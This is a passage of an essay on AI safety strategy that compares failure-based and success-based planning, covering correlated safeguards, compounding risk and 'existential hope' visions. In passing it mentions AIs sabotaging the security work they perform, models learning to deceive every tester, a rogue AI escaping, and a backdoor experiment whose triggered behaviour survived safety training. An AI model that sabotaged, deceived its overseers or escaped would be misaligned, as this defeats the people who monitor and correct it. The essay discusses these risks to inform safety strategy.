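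He compared the task to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that safely melts the slime and a weak flashlight for spotting it, and they can stand still until the way is clear. The lamp represents progress on safety, the flashlight represents risk evaluation, and standing still represents restraint in building more capable systems. The explorers can get better at all three without a map of the cave.

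Carlsmith recommended aiming for intermediate goals, such as a global pause or AIs that can safely do alignment research, but added that people who reach one still have to find a path from there to victory or costly non-failure. His own planning stopped at safe access to the benefits of a minimal superintelligence, which could then help with whatever came next.

Long plans also have a weakness that work on separate risks does not. When someone on a forum wanted AI safety advocates to write comprehensive plans, a commenter replied that any single plan needs many things to go right and will therefore fail for reasons its makers did not foresee. Plans can also make people slower to adapt. In the commenter's view, most successful movements took whatever gains they could at the time and prepared to get more. The first person answered that those movements had more time than AI safety might have,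 and that even a plan that will probably fail shows people their options. The commenter agreed, as long as nobody attempts the plan in a way that rules out others.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a similar criticism of Google's safety plan of April 2025, which the post's author considered the best from any leading AI company. The post lists eight conditions that it says must all be true for the plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight were. The author wanted overlapping plans, so that at least one would work whichever conditions turned out to be false. This is a good argument for having several success stories instead of one, but it doesn't show that we can do without them.

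Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came closer to doing without concrete success stories in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The essay describes a world with much more advanced AI and deliberately doesn't look beyond it. They argued that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

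For catastrophic risks they recommended resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, is an example of learning from a failure. The new limits on trading included circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far too quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor sorted resilience measures into four groups. They called the first three "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens with AI. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, for instance by hiring more technical staff in government. The third includes early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

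Measures in the fourth group, such as the open release of AI models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. But to choose them, a government has to judge which kind of future is more likely, a question people can avoid only by sticking to measures that work in every future.

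The best-known philosophical defence of this attitude is Karl Popper's in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that reformers should fight society's most urgent evils instead of trying to build an ideal society. He thought people could agree more easily that a particular evil was intolerable than on what an ideal society would look like. He also thought that small reforms do limited damage when they go wrong, so people can learn from the mistake and correct it. Rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint is harder to correct and tends to require a few people with a great deal of power, and a pivotal act carried out by one AI project has much the same faults.

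Popper's point about agreement applies fairly well to AI, since people who wanted very different futures signed the July 2026 statement on slowing down. But Popper was writing about evils that people could already see, such as poverty. An AI takeover is only a prediction, and people disagree about it almost as much as they do about ideals. His point about correcting mistakes also holds only if people survive them.

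Some AI developers have reached a similar position because they expect to have little time. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that researchers are unlikely to understand the problem deeply enough in time, and even less likely to know that they have. It still predicts that people will "muddle through" to a likely good outcome. Karnofsky had written two success stories, one in which AI improves gradually and one in which it improves suddenly. Both depend on a leading AI company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. He went further in *Success without dignity*, saying he did not think stories like these were the only hope.

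### Failures that nobody listed

Developers often overlook failures that seem obvious afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor described a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows early enough for a prediction to be useful. An early version of the Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to have them.

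Both products performed fairly limited tasks, and more general systems can fail in many more ways. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should rely less on predicting risks and more on resilience. Incomplete lists are therefore a serious problem for the logical claim, but they can support the practical one, provided people also prepare for surprises.

That preparation won't help if the first serious mistake is final. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes this point with the example of a space probe, which engineers cannot physically repair after launch. They can install an antenna for software updates, but a team that relied on the antenna and took fewer precautions would probably lose the probe. Unlisted failures are much more dangerous if AI can permanently take control than if it can't. This is the main reason resilience appeals more to Narayanan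 and Kapoor than to people who expect superintelligence.

Lists of failures can also leave out problems that are not disasters. A writer on LessWrong observed that people usually justify each kind of AI safety work with a particular failure. For example, they study how models reason because nobody may understand the models, and they work on cybersecurity because someone might steal one. The writer then asked what would happen if the work succeeded. If researchers could give an AI any values they liked, which values should they choose? If they could read every AI's reasoning, would a world full of extremely capable AIs be safe for people? If they could control AIs using a moderate amount of resources, what would make everyone do so? The writer noticed these problems by imagining success, though a list of failures can include them once somebody has thought of them.

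### Fixes that cause other failures

A safety measure can also make a different failure more likely. *The enemy gets the last hit* compares this to a flood barrier that keeps water out of a business district but sends it into an orphanage. The post criticizes many AI safety papers for amounting to "We found a problem, then we fixed it." That approach works in chemical engineering, where a catalyst can speed up a slow reaction. The post argues that AI safety is more like cybersecurity, where defenders who block one attack have to ask where the next will come from.

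Restrictions on who can obtain powerful AI are an example. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that they would seem appealing, and possibly necessary, to someone who expects superintelligence. But they argued that the restrictions would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so one flaw could affect every product built on the same model. Microsoft Windows had this problem in the 2000s, when so many computers ran it that worms could spread widely. The restrictions would also prevent most outside researchers from examining the models closely enough to make them safer.

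A company might also use AIs to protect its computers from thieves. Carlsmith pointed out that AIs can sabotage a company's security more easily if they do most of the security work. Relying on them this heavily would therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of sabotage. Even preventing accidents may do harm if an accident would have persuaded governments to ban dangerous research.

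Someone who works on one failure at a time can easily miss these effects, because each fix succeeds when judged on its own. A success story makes them easier to notice, because all the fixes have to work in the same world. A thorough risk analysis could also find them if the analysts compared the fixes with one another.

A chess beginner could try to memorize every trap an opponent might set, but it is easier to learn one sound opening, which avoids many traps the beginner has never heard of. A good route to safe AI might likewise rule out many failures at once. For instance, if nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent, people do not need to know all the ways one could deceive them.

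The analogy makes success stories look better than they are, because chess players have tested the standard openings in a huge number of games and nobody has ever tested a route to safe superintelligence. A player who learns an opening also has to learn its traps, and a ban on superintelligent agents has traps too, such as secret projects and cheaper computing power.

### Safeguards that fail together

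Engineers who cannot list every possible failure often use several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined whether this would work for alignment. They gave the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together only once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail in the same cases, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

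The truth is probably somewhere in between, but even one shared weakness can add more risk than all the others combined. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI systems learn to deceive everyone who tests them, and this would defeat all ten safeguards. The total risk is then at least 2%, which is 200 million times the risk if the safeguards failed independently.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. These include developers' unwillingness to accept the extra cost or lower performance that safety requires, a sudden jump in what AI can do, and a tendency to deceive that appears early in a model's development. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and did not measure how often the techniques would fail together. They did cite an experiment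 by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove hidden bad behaviour that a particular trigger set off.

They recommended prioritizing safeguards with different weaknesses, even if these are less reliable. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first one does, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% risk. People can choose safeguards this way without a success story, but they need to know what the safeguards have in common, which a list of separate failures will not show.

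### Small risks over a long time

Avoiding failure for a year doesn't ensure avoiding it permanently, because even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of an AI catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One writer on theories of victory therefore wanted the yearly risk to keep falling, not just stay low. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the total chance of a catastrophe stays below 10% over any length of time.

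A commenter replied that a constant yearly risk of catastrophe would be acceptable if it were low enough. If people could expect many millions of years to pass before a catastrophe, they would probably have better uses for their resources than reducing the risk further. At one in ten million a year, for example, the total risk over ten thousand years is about 0.1%. The writer accepted this as an alternative.

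They still disagreed about which part is difficult. The commenter thought nearly all the work was reaching a low rate. The writer suggested that the danger of nuclear war might have been acceptable after the Soviet Union collapsed if the danger had kept declining, but it did not. People can become less careful once a danger seems small, and new technology can increase it again.

Carlsmith did not include permanent safety in his definition of solving alignment, because he thought that demanding it meant trying to control the future too tightly. Solving alignment in his sense would not guarantee safety even for the next few decades, since one developer might solve the problem after another developer's rogue AI had escaped. But people who had solved it would have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining dangers.

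This is a sensible way to limit the problem, because nobody can plan for every danger over the next thousand years. The approach depends on the help arriving in time and on people using it to reduce the yearly risk. If they only deal with one emergency after another while the risk stays at 1%, they have the same problem as people who propose a delay without a plan for using it.

### One way to win, many ways to lose

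The LessWrong writer who asked what would happen if safety work succeeded also argued more generally for starting from success. The writer reasoned that there are many ways to lose and to win, but people have to avoid every way of losing and need only one way of winning. The writer concluded that trying to avoid every way of losing was a bad long-term strategy, but accepted that people should spread their bets and consistently avoid failure.

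Simple arithmetic makes this look very persuasive. If there are 20 independent failures and people have a 95% chance of avoiding each one, they have about a 36% chance of avoiding all 20. If there are 20 independent paths to success and each has a 10% chance of working, there is about an 88% chance that at least one works.

But these two calculations cannot both be true of the same world. A path works only if it avoids every failure. So if both lists are complete, the chance that some path works equals the chance that people avoid every failure, and that chance cannot be both 36% and 88%.

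The most likely mistake is assuming that the paths to success are independent, since many would fail for the same reason. Suppose all 20 require AI companies to accept limits on what they build, there is a 30% chance that the companies do, and each path then has a one in three chance of working. Each path still has a 10% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works falls from 88% to about 30%.

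The 36% figure for failures is just as unreliable, because failures are correlated too, as Soares had accepted his conditions for survival were. If the same care prevents all 20 failures, the chance of avoiding them all could be as high as 95%. It could also be much lower than 36% if preventing one disaster tends to cause another. In the most extreme case, exactly one of the 20 is certain to happen, so the chance of avoiding them all is zero, even though each has only a 5% chance if they are equally likely.

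A commenter on *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* made a more careful version of the argument, saying that many measures that are each unlikely to work might together make a strategy that probably works, as long as they do not interfere with one another. Some do interfere. For example, people cannot support a worldwide pause while also helping a careful company race ahead of its rivals, at least not for long.

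The asymmetry can still help people decide what to work on, even though it does not show that success is more likely than it seems. Some failures matter only on certain paths, and a fix may be worth little unless somebody makes another change too. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a safe but expensive way to build AI, and there is a 2% chance that all the companies would adopt it. The chance that this path works is 1%. Guaranteeing that researchers find the method would raise that chance to only 2%, while raising the chance of adoption to 20% would raise it to 10%. People who list only technical failures would miss this, because companies' refusal to pay for the method is not a technical failure.

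The LessWrong writer thought that starting from failures probably led the field as a whole to put its effort in the wrong places, and also made people gloomier. This supports the idea that the shortage of success stories has affected strategy, but it was the writer's impression, and the writer did not compare how people chose their work. The writer also approved of work that helps in many futures, such as training more researchers, but warned that even such work can backfire. A community can grow so fast that it gets worse, and research into how models work can help people build more dangerous ones.

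How much a researcher needs a success story depends on the work. Someone who designs an inspection system for a treaty needs to know which countries would sign, what they would be allowed to build and how long the treaty would have to last. Someone who studies how to catch a deceptive model can work from a much less detailed story, because Plan A, Karnofsky's playbook and using AIs for alignment research all require people to know when a model is lying.

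## Existential hope: the case for positive visions and the sceptical replies

People may avoid every disaster on a list and still not know what kind of world they want. Some writers think AI safety should pay much more attention to that question, and many of them call their subject existential hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced the term in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) while trying to repair the definition of existential catastrophe.

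Under the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a loss of humanity's potential short of extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe by this definition. Yet people had the same reasons to prevent it as they would have had if humanity had never escaped.

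"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. An existential eucatastrophe is the opposite, an event that leaves the future with much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

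Suppose a good long-run future is worth 100, any other future is worth nothing, and a free humanity has a 60% chance of reaching the good one, so the expected value is 60. If the regime takes over and leaves a one in twenty chance of regaining that freedom, the expected value falls to 3. If people then escape, it returns to 60, a twentyfold increase and clearly a eucatastrophe. If they instead lose their last chance of escape, it falls from 3 to 0, and humanity suffers its second existential catastrophe.

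An event that people already expected can't raise the expected value of the future by much. Suppose survival is worth 100 and doom is worth 0. If humanity survived superintelligence, someone with a P(doom) of 90% would see the expected value rise from 10 to 100. For someone with a P(doom) of 5%, it would rise only from 95 to 100, which is too little to count as a eucatastrophe. So the pessimist has a 10% chance of a eucatastrophe to hope for, while the optimist has almost no existential hope about AI in the technical sense.

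Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, reasoned similarly when a reader suggested brain emulation and the automation of all necessary work as goals. He wasn't sure that either would raise long-run expected value, because people would probably develop them eventually anyway.

Most people who use the term now mean something looser. In Conn's *Planning for Existential Hope* (2018), the researcher Anders Sandberg explains it as the possibility that the future is grander than we expect. Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's post had worried that the phrase sounded like the opposite of existential despair, and many people do use it for a feeling. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, also has a programme called Existential Hope. According to *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* (Skoglund and elteerkers, 2023),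 Foresight counts inventions such as safe fusion energy as possible eucatastrophes, without saying how much they would have to raise the expected value.

Existential hope can refer to the chance of a good future, a feeling, or a programme for promoting positive visions, and one can exist without the others. A cheerful person may not expect a eucatastrophe, and a project that makes its readers feel hopeful may not change the chance of a good future.

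### What the hope projects have produced

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit focused on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, held a contest in worldbuilding, which means designing a detailed, consistent fictional world. The announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, asked for a hopeful and plausible world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. Entrants had to write a timeline from 2022 with at least two events and one statistic for each year, plus two stories about a day in someone's life. They also had to explain how their world had kept AGI under control and avoided an arms race.

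The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* reports that 144 teams from 44 countries took part. If each team submitted a timeline, the contest alone produced more than four times as many success stories as there are posts under LessWrong's success tag. Hopeful stories are scarce, then, only if stories like these are excluded, and there are reasons to exclude them.

The main reason is that the rules assumed much of the success. They specified that there had been no major wars or global catastrophes, that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that the future was "looking bright". FLI explained that these assumptions would make entrants concentrate on how the world had avoided disaster. But several commenters thought that no plausible story could satisfy all the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of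 AGI, and could not see how the world would still look so ordinary after five. An organiser replied that a rapid takeoff wasn't guaranteed, since Metaculus forecasters gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than five years. That figure still made the contest's scenario one of the less likely ones.

The winning entry, "To Light" by Mako Yass, mostly describes a future world rather than how to reach it. In that world, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), dove-shaped drones deliver free sachets of a medicine that greatly extends life, and every person owns a share of all resources. The entry does cover part of how to get there, with tests that reveal what an AI system intends and expects before anyone releases it. Such tests still have to be invented, because present ones show only how an AI behaves now, as Xerxes of Google DeepMind noted.

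In "Hall of Mirrors", which shared third prize, the world's only AGI is kept in strict quarantine while narrower systems do most of the work. AI has advanced slowly, partly because computing is expensive and politics has reduced funding. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, led the team. On the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that quickly and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He still expected humanity to survive, because he thought AGI would take longer than it does in his story.

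Professional researchers also entered, and a team from two Cambridge research centres won a second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). FLI hoped the timelines would give it ideas for policy, and said that several of its existing policy projects had begun at a worldbuilding event in 2019. It did not name those projects, so outsiders can't tell how much the event contributed to them.

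The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme has a podcast, essays and a free course. The course teaches backcasting, as the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* explains. Students choose a desirable future and work back to the present, much as MIRI did in 2017. Foresight meant the course mainly for newcomers, and told LessWrong's readers in *Worldbuilding hopeful AI futures* that the material was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for them. In May 2026 Existential Hope announced another contest, with $10,000 for maps of "AI futures worth building".

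The closest thing to a route is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that the Foresight Institute published in August 2025 after interviews with more than twenty experts. In one, powerful tools with little ability to act on their own provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The other is an attempt to make Buterin's defensive acceleration concrete. Both include timelines, necessary conditions and trade-offs. Metaculus posted forecasting questions about their milestones, so readers can check later whether the world is moving towards either scenario.

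Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* calls its scenarios "not predictions or endorsements", and they are plausible only if their conditions hold. The hardest condition for the first scenario to meet is probably that every company stops at tools when a more autonomous system would earn more. Foresight took up this problem in a later podcast, asking FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre about incentives and legal liability. Plan A built its scenario around a comparable problem.

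### Hope as a motive

In *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, Jan Wehner (2025) recalls that during a course on AGI strategy he kept dismissing hopeful scenarios as unrealistic and a distraction from avoiding doom. He then decided that this attitude was dull, and that everyone who worries about doom should also picture the future they are fighting for. Thinking about catastrophe all day can be depressing, and he found it more fulfilling to work towards something good. He thought this might also make people more productive and protect them from burnout.

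Skoglund and elteerkers, who list arguments on both sides, note that many of the first people to study existential risk, including Bostrom and Sandberg, were transhumanists. Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from ageing and other biological limits. Perhaps these early researchers worried about losing the future because they expected so much from it, or perhaps people who enjoy thinking about the distant future tend to notice both its promise and its dangers. Skoglund and elteerkers disclose their own interest in the question, as elteerkers runs Foresight's hope programme and Skoglund is her partner.

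Experiments on health messages provide better evidence, though about a different subject. They compare gain-framed messages, which tell people what they will gain if they act (for instance, that their lungs will recover if they stop smoking), with loss-framed messages, which tell them what they will suffer if they don't. Supporters of hopeful writing about AI have cited a 2012 meta-analysis of 94 published studies, which found that gain-framed messages were slightly better at getting people to do things that prevent disease. The correlation was 0.083, and a published correction lowered it to 0.075. If about half of people overall act, this means roughly 54 in 100 act after a gain-framed message and 46 after a loss-framed one.

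The effect appeared only for preventive behaviour. Framing made no clear difference to attitudes, intentions or whether people took tests that detect disease. Another review, *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012), combined 32 comparisons with 11,814 participants and found no significant difference. Vaccination may be the closest of these cases to AI safety, because people accept a small burden now to prevent a disaster that may never reach them. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* also found no clear difference in how much inactive adults exercised, although gain-framed messages did better in studies of the general population.

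None of this research tested visions of the future. Both kinds of message in the studies describe the same choice and name something the reader can do about it, such as wearing sunscreen. A story about 2045 may not give its readers anything to do. The studies also compare hope with fear, whereas most supporters of positive visions want to add hope to the existing warnings. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech combined the two, since he spent the first part on segregation and poverty, though a commenter on Skoglund and elteerkers' post cited it as a dream and not a nightmare.

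Sceptics think hope may also attract the wrong people. Skoglund and elteerkers mention technology enthusiasts who underestimate the difficulties and could speed up dangerous work. Hope could make the problem seem less urgent, and people who expect paradise may lose interest after the first setback. Fear has the advantage of giving even a politician who cares nothing for the distant future a selfish reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it could kill people alive today.

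Warnings about AGI can also attract people who go on to build it. *Positive visions for AI*, a 2024 essay by the bloggers Rudolf and Florence, notes that Sam Altman said he had become interested in AGI through Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning against it. But the same essay describes how DeepMind and OpenAI began as hugely ambitious projects, and quotes DeepMind's aim to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". That positive vision attracted a great many people to the work that now worries safety researchers.

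### A target that everyone can share

A vision might also help people work together. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, told Conn that many projects identify threats to humanity but few offer guidance on what to aim for. She wanted to create common knowledge of better futures so that people could coordinate to reach them. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, similarly complained that people had concentrated on making technology powerful and neglected how to steer it and where to go with it.

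In his blog essay "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly", Holden Karnofsky explained why such a target is hard to supply. Descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge. They also tend to sound homogeneous, because a writer can describe only a few ways of living and readers suspect that everybody would have to live like that. And they tend to sound alien, because most people are uncomfortable with anything very different from what they know. Homogeneity is the most serious problem for anyone who wants a shared target, because making a vision more concrete also makes it look more like something people will have to put up with.

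People also want different things. Wehner lists six popular visions, including mind uploading, cities built as vertical forests, publicly owned robots that do the work, and small new states that compete for citizens. Some people could live in the forest city while others uploaded themselves, but it is harder to see how the same factories could be both publicly owned and controlled by competing private states. In the comments on Cotton-Barratt's 2015 post, one reader hoped for worldwide veganism, technology that would let people stop working, and an end to violence in Islam. Another reader liked the list but doubted that an end to work would improve society unless the wealth could be distributed fairly. These hopes would also affect Muslims and farmers, who had not been consulted.

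This also reflects an old political worry, which Popper shared. Skoglund and elteerkers quote Carlsmith's warning that people who believe they are building paradise have been very willing to "crush and suppress any opposition". A superintelligence would give such people far more power than any earlier utopian movement had.

Supporters have tried several ways around the problem. Eric Drexler and Mark Miller proposed aiming for "Paretotopia", in which society moves towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. Few large changes pass that test, since even a cure for ageing would harm nursing home companies. But a society as rich as they imagined could afford to compensate the losers. Kevin Kelly's "protopia" describes a world that keeps getting slightly better, without a final state.

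Gaia Dempsey, another of Conn's interviewees, likes worldbuilding because it lets many visions exist together. This makes it fairer, but 144 worlds do not make a shared target. "To Light" divides wealth almost perfectly evenly, while great inequality persists in "Hall of Mirrors". These visions might share the wish for a world that is safe and still free to choose. A commenter suggested "existential security" as an alternative to existential hope, and elteerkers thought it was a great term. People might be able to agree on that much, but Convergence's tests for an endgame already require it, and it can be explained without describing a paradise.

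### Choosing what to work on

The strongest claim for thinking about good futures is that it changes what people should do. The philosopher William MacAskill argued this in "Better Futures", an essay series published by Forethought in 2025. He treated the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving humanity achieves on average only 10% of what it could have, the expected value is 8% of the best possible.

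Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives would have 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Guaranteeing instead that humanity achieves everything possible if it survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, the problem of mediocre futures is 36 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

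MacAskill's figure is only 10%, even for a world that has survived and grown rich, because he thinks a single moral mistake can waste most of a future's value. A civilization might, for example, give its citizens wonderful lives while mistreating a far larger number of digital minds that could suffer. Many people in the past did not recognise slavery as a serious wrong, and he saw no guarantee that our descendants would recognise their own moral mistakes.

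But a bigger problem isn't necessarily one that people can do more about. In MacAskill's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth as much as raising the average quality of a surviving future from 10% to 10.125%, because either change brings the product of chance and quality to 8.1%. Someone who finds the first easier should do that, even though the second problem has far more room for improvement. Skoglund and elteerkers list several reasons to expect the first to be easier. Researchers may know of no practical way to have a large and lasting effect other than reducing existential risk. They may also have to wait centuries to learn whether an attempt to improve the distant future worked. And if people who survive would come to agree on good values anyway, trying to improve their values now adds little.

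Bostrom advised putting survival first. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", he had calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the universe by more than ten million years, because the good future would last so much longer than that.

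How far MacAskill and Bostrom disagree depends on which futures count as OK. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom defines existential catastrophe relative to the best future humanity could reach. If a future stuck at 10% of its potential is a catastrophe, preventing it is already part of following maxipok. MacAskill and Bostrom differ over futures in the middle. If one future would achieve 60% of the possible value and another 90%, and neither counts as a catastrophe, maxipok gives no reason to prefer the better one, whereas MacAskill thinks people should work hard to get it.

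Others would leave the choice of a future to people who know more. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what kind of future would be best. MIRI's 2017 strategy had a similar stage. If this is possible, today's researchers don't have to describe a good future, and trying to might do harm by committing humanity to their mistakes.

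The economist Robin Hanson objected that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes during the reflection would take something like a world government. The reflection might also start too late. Skoglund and elteerkers argue that AI could bring a radically different world within decades, and developers already have to decide what values to give their systems. Wehner feared that developers might prevent a takeover by permanently fixing our present values in an AI, which would end moral progress.

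His example is a good reason to think about where a safety measure would leave humanity, but a weaker reason to describe paradise. A developer who wants to leave room for moral progress needs to know which decisions people could never reverse, and can find that out without knowing what that progress will be.

### Hope is not evidence

Rudolf and Florence thought that too much attention to catastrophe could help bring it about. They compared this to the story of Oedipus, whose father heard that his son would kill him and ordered the child's death. The boy survived, grew up elsewhere, and later killed his father without knowing they were related. But the myth is a warning about bad safety measures. The father's mistake was to choose a cruel and unreliable precaution, and a more optimistic king could have made the same mistake.

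They also suggested that stories could influence AI more directly. AI models learn from what people write about AI, so a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might learn that AIs are supposed to behave that way. Existential Hope devoted a podcast episode to this idea in June 2026, titled "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way". If the idea is right, hopeful stories could make success more likely, and not just make it seem more likely. But the useful stories would be those in which AIs behave well. A detailed account of how China and the United States verify a treaty would do little to teach a model good behaviour.

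Apart from that possibility, a vision of a good future gives no reason to expect it. For example, the FLI contest's rules required 144 teams to describe worlds without a catastrophe, so the lack of catastrophes in their entries is no evidence about the real 2045. Vassar understood this about his own entry. A reader who finishes "To Light" with a lower P(doom) has probably made the kind of error that psychologists found in people who had imagined a Carter victory.

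The reply is that people who have read mostly about disaster have made the same error in the other direction, and that a few hopeful stories would restore the balance. Skoglund and elteerkers think popular culture is biased towards dystopia, and FLI calls the media's picture of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian". A second bias can sometimes cancel the first, but nobody knows how large either one is. A forecaster who suspects she has read too many horror stories would do better to check how often comparable warnings came true than to read an equal number of hopeful stories.

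Positive visions can even raise a person's P(doom). Someone might regard a peaceful, prosperous world that never develops beyond today's values as a success. After reading MacAskill, she might decide that such a world would permanently lose most of what humanity could have achieved, which makes it an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Her P(doom) would then rise, although she considers each outcome as likely as before.

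Pessimism may also have caused the lack of hopeful stories, rather than resulted from it. Rudolf and Florence noticed that hopes for AI had shrunk as AI came closer. The founders of the safety movement talked about colonizing the universe, while their successors talk about avoiding extinction. Rudolf and Florence gave three causes: pessimists concentrate on preventing a disaster they think is imminent, people in policy avoid anything that sounds like science fiction, and rapid progress has drawn attention to concrete research. In the first, pessimism comes before the lack of hopeful stories. All three are only the two writers' impressions, though their account fits the dates at MIRI, which set out to build a good superintelligence years before Yudkowsky wrote about dying with dignity.

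### Who gains from hopeful talk

Another argument for positive visions is that they would win support for safety from people who now oppose it. Skoglund and elteerkers had in mind the effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as quickly as possible and feel that people concerned about AI risk ignore AI's benefits. Someone building a risky technology might listen to a person who shares their excitement about it. The two writers admitted that talking to accelerationists could also make the safety advocate more relaxed about the risk.

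FLI held the contest because it worried that vivid pictures of danger make people react to the mere possibility of disaster and oppose a technology altogether. It added that reassuring people about solutions is not enough, because people also need a reason to tolerate any risk, and a description of the benefits gives them one. FLI has campaigned for strict limits on AI and clearly wasn't trying to help AI companies, but a company that wants the public to accept more risk could easily use the same method.

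Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was aware of this problem, and in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he explained why he and his company had said little about the benefits of AI. He thought talking about risks had more effect, because markets would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended much more on what people chose to do. He also thought that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their products, and that spending too much time promoting one's own business was bad for the soul. He disliked executives who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he wanted to avoid associations with science fiction, which make listeners take the subject less seriously.

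Amodei's 2024 essay described the benefits of AI at length, including 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, because he thought that people needed something to fight for and that fear alone would not be enough. It also proposed a way to get there, in which democracies gain a lead in AI by securing their supply of chips, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from their rivals. That plan suited an American AI company very well at the time. By September 2026 Amodei wanted companies to slow down, which is at least some evidence that his hopes had not committed him to speed.

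Amodei's first reason is also an argument against much of the hope programme. If companies will develop new medicines because they can sell them, nobody needs to campaign for a future with new medicines. But no company will earn much by making sure that poor countries share the wealth, or that people treat digital minds well if these turn out to be conscious, so someone persuaded by Amodei could still work on those goals.

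Hopeful talk is most useful to companies when it makes delay look cruel. Rudolf and Florence point out that more than 50 million people die against their will every year, and conclude that medicine should reach its limit "as fast as possible". They also want great caution about AI that improves itself, but don't say what should happen when the two aims conflict. As a rough estimate, if superintelligence would save all 50 million, each year of delay would mean 50 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points would save about the same number on average. A year's delay that lowers the risk by more than this is worth it, even for someone who cares only about people living now. For anyone with a P(doom) of 10% or 20%, that is a small reduction to expect from a year's delay.

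Some visions avoid the problem because they support restraint. Foresight's scenario about tools, for example, promises many of AI's benefits without AGI. If it is right, people who want cures for their diseases don't have to accept a race to superintelligence, and the companies lose one of their best arguments for racing.

### Destinations and routes

Work on destinations is most useful when it is about values. Wehner imagined a world in which AI does all the work and noticed that he would miss being able to contribute. He didn't need to know how that world had come about to learn this. Governments may need to do similar thinking before they decide who will own the wealth AI produces or what rights a digital mind should have. The case for doing it early is strongest where a decision will be hard to reverse.

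A positive vision is less useful for finding a strategy, although Wehner thought it could help there too. He found it easier to think of ideas after turning "stop AI power concentration" into "build abundant access to AI". But these are different aims, and the positive one was easier to work on partly because it left out some of the problem. Everyone could have access to excellent AI while one government controlled the army and the data centres, and wide access makes it easier for criminals to misuse AI.

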